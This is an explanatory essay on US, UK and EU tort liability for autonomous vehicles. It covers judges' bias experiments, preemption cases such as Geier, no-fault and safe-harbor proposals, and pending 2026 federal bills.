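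### Whether judges are harder on machines

The punitive award might reflect hostility to a new technology, anger at how Tesla behaved, or both, and a single verdict can't show which. Experiments can at least hold the defendant's behavior constant. For *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Rachlinski and Wistrich gave written cases to 967 judges at judicial conferences in the United States and Canada. They cite Graham's 2012 remark that the public can exaggerate the harms of an innovation, and wanted to know whether judges do the same.

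In each case a taxi hit a pedestrian after light reflecting off a mirrored building made the road look clear. Half of the judges read that the light had fooled a human driver, and the other half read that it had fooled the sensors of a fully self-driving car. All the judges read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates.

In the first experiment, 531 judges divided fault between a taxi and a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average, they put 52% of the fault on the taxi when it drove itself and 43% when a person drove it. The nine-point gap matters more than its size suggests because a plaintiff who is more than half to blame recovers nothing under the rules in those states. About 67% of judges assigned the self-driving taxi at least half the fault, compared with 51% for the human-driven one.

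In the second experiment, 436 judges read that the taxi company had accepted full liability, so they only had to set damages for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 for the self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the human-driven one. But the median was $100,000 in both groups, so the difference in averages came from unusually low and high awards. For example, 6% of judges awarded nothing against the self-driving taxi, compared with 13% against the human-driven one. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure.

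Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against autonomous vehicles. The damages result is the better evidence for this, because the injuries were identical. They acknowledge that the fault result could have an explanation other than bias, since a person may err in a moment of inattention, while a machine's error may come from choices that engineers had time to test. The size of the gap also depended on the human driver. When the driver was called Bonnie, judges gave the taxi 47% of the fault on average, which was not statistically different from the self-driving figure.

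The judges read short written scenarios, with no lawyers to argue that the technology prevents other crashes. They decided fault and damages, not whether a design was defective, and in real trials juries usually decide such questions. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that the effect might fade as the cars become familiar.

They also review studies of cars controlled jointly by a person and a machine, in which people showed no real bias against the machine and sometimes blamed the human more. The *Benavides* jury likewise put two-thirds of the fault on McGee, and juries in two earlier trials cleared Tesla when its own customers or their passengers sued. So if people do judge new technology more harshly, this probably threatens robotaxi companies more than makers of driver assistance. The first experiment also suggests that driving as well as a person would not be enough to protect robotaxi companies,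 since its judges blamed a machine more than a person for the same mistake.

### Safer cars and routine claims

Glancy and colleagues expected claims eventually to become routine and much rarer. This could happen even if courts continue to judge self-driving systems strictly. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports Waymo's finding that its driverless cars, over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in comparable driving.

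The average award in the judges' experiment was 29% higher for the self-driving taxi. If every award rose by that much while injuries fell by 82%, the total would still be less than a quarter of the total for human drivers' crashes. This estimate is crude because injured people may be quicker to sue a large company than a driver with little insurance, and one punitive award like the one in *Benavides* could outweigh thousands of ordinary claims.

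A design choice can be defective even if the car has a low crash rate. Suppose the robotaxi that hit the cyclist belonged to a fleet with Waymo's record. The company could show that its cars are far safer than human drivers, but the risk-utility test compares the car with a better-designed version of the same car. If gentle early braking would have prevented more injuries than it caused, the half-second delay could be a defect in an otherwise very safe car. An overall crash rate can also hide a design choice that makes one type of crash more common while other types become rarer. Under the consumer-expectations test, a good record could count against the company, because people come to expect more of cars that seldom crash.

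Crash rates would be more useful to a court if they were compared across versions of the software. An increase in injuries to cyclists after the engineers introduced the delay would strongly support her case, and a decrease would strongly support the company's.

Claims become routine when lawyers can predict their outcomes, which took decades of similar cases for conventional cars. Software might shorten that process, because a finding that one setting is defective would be relevant to every car that has it. But a company can change the setting overnight, and the next crash would then involve a different design. Courts have rarely required manufacturers to update products that were not defective when sold, though Glancy and colleagues thought that cheap, nearly instant updates might change this.

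Graham's predictions also left open whether driving software is a product. Strict products liability does not cover services, and courts treat a chauffeur's work as a service. A robotaxi company sells rides rather than cars, so it could argue that it is more like a chauffeur than a carmaker.

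## Whether courts or lawmakers set the rules

A legislature could settle in one sentence whether driving software is a product, while courts might need years of cases. In their 2016 digest for the National Academies Press, Glancy, Peterson and Graham expected manufacturers to go further and press for preemption if early cases proved costly. Congress can preempt claims expressly, as in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which greatly limits suits against websites over what their users post. A federal regulation can also preempt claims even when the statute behind it does not expressly do so, as in the leading case, which involved a car.

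### A lawsuit over a missing air bag

Alexis Geier was injured in a crash while driving a 1987 Honda Accord that had no air bag. A federal safety standard required manufacturers to put passive restraints, such as air bags or automatic seat belts, in some but not all of their 1987 cars. Geier and her parents sued under the tort law of the District of Columbia, claiming that Honda was negligent in leaving out a driver's air bag.

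In *Geier et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc., et al* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court first considered a clause in the federal vehicle safety act of 1966 that stops states from setting conflicting safety standards. The Court held that this clause did not cover Geier's suit, because the act also has a saving clause, under which complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law." The saving clause would have little purpose if the act barred every such suit.

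The justices next asked whether the saving clause protected all tort suits. They decided that it only prevents a manufacturer from arguing that compliance with a federal standard automatically defeats a suit. A suit could still fail if it conflicted with the standard's purpose.

Finally, the justices found that Geier's suit conflicted with the federal safety standard. The Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen to phase in a mix of devices gradually. An earlier device that in effect forced people to buckle up had angered the public, and the department feared another backlash if it required air bags everywhere. A mix would also show which devices worked best. If tort law had required an air bag in every car like Geier's, manufacturers would have lost the choice that regulators wanted to give them.

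The vote was five to four. According to the Federalist Society, the dissenters objected to the majority's "unprecedented use of inferences from regulatory history and commentary."

The U.S. Supreme Court limited *Geier* in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), which concerned a later version of the same standard. Manufacturers could choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for rear inner seats. The Court held that people could still sue over the choice of a lap belt, because giving manufacturers that choice was not a significant objective of the regulation. SCOTUSblog concluded that *Geier* now applies only where the records show that the agency was seriously committed to giving manufacturers a choice.

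The cyclist in the earlier example was hit by a robotaxi that waited half a second for its camera to confirm what the radar had detected. If regulators had only capped such delays at one second, the cap would be a minimum standard, and she could still argue that half a second was too long. If they had deliberately let companies try different delays to learn which saved the most lives, her suit might conflict with that plan. Robotaxi companies can't make much use of this argument yet. Marchant and Lindor noted in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012) that NHTSA had no safety standards specific to autonomous vehicles. There was still none for driving systems in 2026, when bills in Congress would have ordered the first.

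### Safe harbors and no-fault compensation

A safe harbor preserves the right to sue but gives a company a defense if it met a stated safety standard. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld proposed a similar rule, under which a manufacturer would escape design-defect liability if testing before sale showed its car was at least twice as safe as conventional cars and if it warned buyers about the remaining risks.

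Abraham and Rabin thought this standard was too easy to meet (*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, 2019). They pointed out that a chainsaw's trigger guard can be defective even if it makes the saw twice as safe as one with no guard. A company with Waymo's reported safety record would probably qualify for Geistfeld's protection, so the cyclist could lose the case even if the half-second delay served no purpose.

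No-fault schemes pay injured people regardless of who was to blame. In the 1960s and 1970s, many states required people with minor car-crash injuries to claim from their own insurers instead of suing. The no-fault movement stalled in the mid-1970s because plaintiffs' lawyers opposed it and the early results were disappointing. Abraham and Rabin counted twelve states that still had such a system.

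Glancy and colleagues also suggested the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 as a model. Congress passed it because lawsuits seemed to threaten the supply of vaccines. Claims go to special officials instead of juries, a tax on vaccines pays for the awards, and damages for pain and suffering can't exceed $250,000. Under a similar scheme, the cyclist could collect without hiring an expert to redesign the braking software, and nobody would have to decide whether the delay was a mistake. But she might receive less than a jury would give her.

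### Acting early or waiting

Marchant and Lindor argued for protecting manufacturers in the same symposium issue as Graham's 2012 article. They said a car could be much safer than human drivers and still ruin its maker. After any crash, an expert could propose a small software change that would have prevented it. The manufacturer would almost always lose when the cost of that change was compared with a death or serious injury.

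Marchant and Lindor doubted that a good overall safety record would help a manufacturer in court. In the 1990s, General Motors argued that its C/K pickup was at least as safe as most vehicles, although the position of its fuel tank increased the risk of fire in side impacts. A Georgia jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages, but an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Marchant and Lindor admitted that protection from liability would weaken the incentive to improve the cars further, but thought it might be better to have imperfect autonomous cars sooner.

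John Villasenor disagreed in a 2014 paper for Brookings. He argued that courts had adapted products liability to new technologies for half a century and could do so again. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding, had saved more than 2,200 lives from 2008 to 2010 without raising liability questions that courts could not handle. If Congress preempted state tort law, it would have to work out the right liability rules itself, and any mistakes would apply in every state. He did want federal safety standards eventually and expected state courts to use them as benchmarks.

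Glancy and colleagues took a middle position. Elsewhere in the National Academies digest, they predicted that policymakers would begin with rudimentary measures based on the law for conventional vehicles and address more novel problems as the cars improved. They also warned that a single incident could change the course of policy. They concluded, in a passage that Marflak (2017) partly reprints in *Legal Considerations for Driverless Vehicles*, that some preemption was "probably inevitable in the long run" for basic safety features and certain programming choices. But regulators did not yet have the information to write sound long-term standards, and companies had been able to innovate without broad preemption. Rules made too early might miss the real problems and be hard to amend.

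So far, events have favored waiting. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune, and Congress has not shielded it from tort suits. Liability has therefore not kept the technology off the road, though Marchant and Lindor feared it might. It may still have delayed some projects or discouraged some companies, but those effects are hard to measure.

Abraham and Rabin proposed keeping the existing system until about 25% of registered vehicles could drive themselves without a human ready to take over. After that, manufacturers would pay into a fund for all bodily injuries arising from the operation of those vehicles, and injured people would not have to prove a defect. The fund would cover medical bills, lost wages and set amounts for substantial pain and suffering. With a few exceptions, such as punitive damages, people could no longer sue over these injuries. Owners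 who carelessly failed to install a software update would not be covered for injuries caused by that failure.

Their main reason was that the concept of a defect would become unworkable. If driving programs become largely uniform and keep changing as they learn from driving, it may become hard to identify a reasonable alternative design. They compared their plan to workers' compensation, which replaced most suits by injured employees against employers a century ago. But they wanted a single federal law, because manufacturers sell the same cars everywhere.

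Their plan would still leave some disputes over what caused a crash. Ellen Bublick, reviewing it for Jotwell in 2018, observed that snow, bad road design or a failure in a roadside network could contribute to a crash, and that someone would have to decide when to attribute the crash to the vehicle.

Calo (2019), in *Commuting to Mars*, thought the plan made sense for the way people use cars today but doubted that they would keep using them that way. Abraham and Rabin mostly assumed that people would own and insure driverless cars, while Calo expected companies or cities to run fleets. He recalled that in the 1990s the Department of Transportation expected automated cars to depend on equipment built into the road and funded a well-received demonstration in 1997, but engineers then took a different approach. He also noted that workers' compensation is state law, so states can experiment with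 it.

Calo has been right about fleets so far. The forecast by Glancy and colleagues has the weakness he identified, because it also assumed mass sales to consumers. Fleets make one part of Abraham and Rabin's plan easier, because a company that owns its cars also installs the updates. But robotaxis are far below a quarter of all registered vehicles, the share the plan requires before it starts.

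Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, objected to preemption and compensation funds more generally. He argued that lawsuits were unlikely to become numerous enough to threaten the industry, and that a fund might reduce the incentive to improve safety. He also thought that economic efficiency alone couldn't justify a step as severe as taking away access to the courts.

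### What states have changed

Separating permission and safety rules from liability rules makes Graham's forecast easier to test. Permission and safety rules govern whether a company may put a car on the road, where the car may drive and what the company must report. Liability rules determine whether an injured person can recover money, and from whom.

State lawmakers began by setting conditions for putting autonomous vehicles on public roads, as Nevada did in 2011 and California in 2012. Villasenor found that neither state's statutes dealt with liability. California's $5 million requirement for testing permits only ensured that money would be available if a court found a company liable. Florida, Michigan and the District of Columbia changed liability slightly by protecting a car's original manufacturer if someone else converted the car into an autonomous one and the conversion was defective.

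By October 2019, 29 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on autonomous vehicles, and governors in 11 states had issued executive orders, according to a count that Johnson cites. Few of these measures changed who is liable. One exception was a 2016 Michigan law that required carmakers running certain driverless ride services to assume liability for incidents in which the automated system is at fault.

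The prediction that one incident can redirect policy has held up well for decisions about whether companies may operate self-driving cars. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing after Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its robotaxis dragged a woman in 2023. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month that several of the cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

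None of these decisions changed what an injured person has to prove. Incidents unsurprisingly affect permits before they affect tort law, because officials can suspend a permit within days, while changing tort law usually takes a statute or a series of court decisions.

California has also changed how police handle traffic violations by cars that have no driver to ticket. Under a 2024 law that took effect in July 2026, officers can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is mainly a tool for regulators, but it could also point a plaintiff's lawyer to a traffic violation that helps prove carelessness. A judge might not let the jury see the notice itself.

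### What Congress has tried to change

The House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act in 2017. It would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles unless their rules matched federal ones, but it would have preserved state tort claims. The bill and a separate Senate bill both died in the Senate in 2018.

Federal regulators then acted without a new statute. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving systems. The order created no new right to sue, but it may help injured people because their lawyers can look for similar crashes in the reports. A report doesn't prove that the system was defective.

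A new version of the SELF DRIVE Act appeared in 2026. If passed, it would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that Waymo and other companies supported it through an industry group, while unions opposed it. A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no.

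The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case before selling an automated driving system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. States could not ban the sale of a system with a safety case, and they could not require their own crash reports. A national database would replace NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order for automated driving systems, but the order would still apply to driver assistance.

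States would keep control over traffic laws, insurance and the operation of vehicles, as long as their rules were unrelated to the design or performance of the driving system. California's freeway ban could be hard to classify under that test. It restricts where cars operate, but the state imposed it because of how the software performed.

The bill would preserve tort suits. Under it, preparing a safety case or reporting crashes "does not exempt a person from liability at common law," wording that closely follows the saving clause in *Geier*. If plaintiffs could obtain the safety case, it might even help them, since it would list hazards the company had considered.

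### The attempt to reverse the saving clause

Bills that are not mainly about driverless cars pose the greater threat to tort suits. In May 2026 Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, offered an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives that would change "does not exempt" to "exempts" in the general saving clause and add the words "for failure to exceed such standard." A manufacturer that met a federal safety standard could then no longer be held liable for failing to exceed it. The company would only have to show that it had complied, rather than showing, as *Geier* requires, that the suit conflicts with what regulators wanted.

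Mast drafted the amendment for a large transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a House committee advanced the bill that month with the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group that lobbied for the change, says the bill included similar language.

In August, U.S. Senators Deb Fischer and Cynthia Lummis introduced the same idea as a separate bill, the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, and four U.S. House members introduced a companion bill. Fischer argued that juries were awarding damages against companies whose vehicles met federal standards, and that this raised insurance and trucking costs. Capitol Releases quotes her: "These decisions are not being driven by the law."

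For now, such a law might not help robotaxi companies much, because no federal standard governs how their software should drive. That could change if Congress also passed the SELF DRIVE Act. Its own saving clause covers the safety-case requirement in the statute, but the act directs NHTSA to turn that requirement into an ordinary safety standard by September 2027. Ordinary standards fall under the general saving clause, which the other bills would reverse. A company could then argue that by completing a safety case, a document it writes itself, it had met the federal standard and could not be liable for failing to do more. The wording permits this argument, though a court might well reject it.

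Glancy and colleagues expected preemption to follow from early cases against driverless vehicles. But the strongest recent push for it came from truckers, insurers and makers of conventional vehicles, and the $243 million verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* was over driver assistance. The preemption proposals are still bills, so the prediction that some preemption will eventually come remains open. American lawmakers have mostly changed the rules on permission and reporting, and have left the courts to decide who pays.

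### Britain and the European Union

Graham's 2012 article and the 2016 forecast concerned American law. Lawmakers elsewhere have been readier to decide who pays for injuries. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate people injured when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to prove a software defect first, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. Britain later set rules for authorizing automated vehicles in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires authorized vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers and makes a company answerable for how each one drives.

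The European Union still bases product liability on defects but has made claims over defective software easier to bring. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software as a product. Courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to supply a software update needed for safety, a duty that Glancy and colleagues thought American courts might eventually impose case by case.
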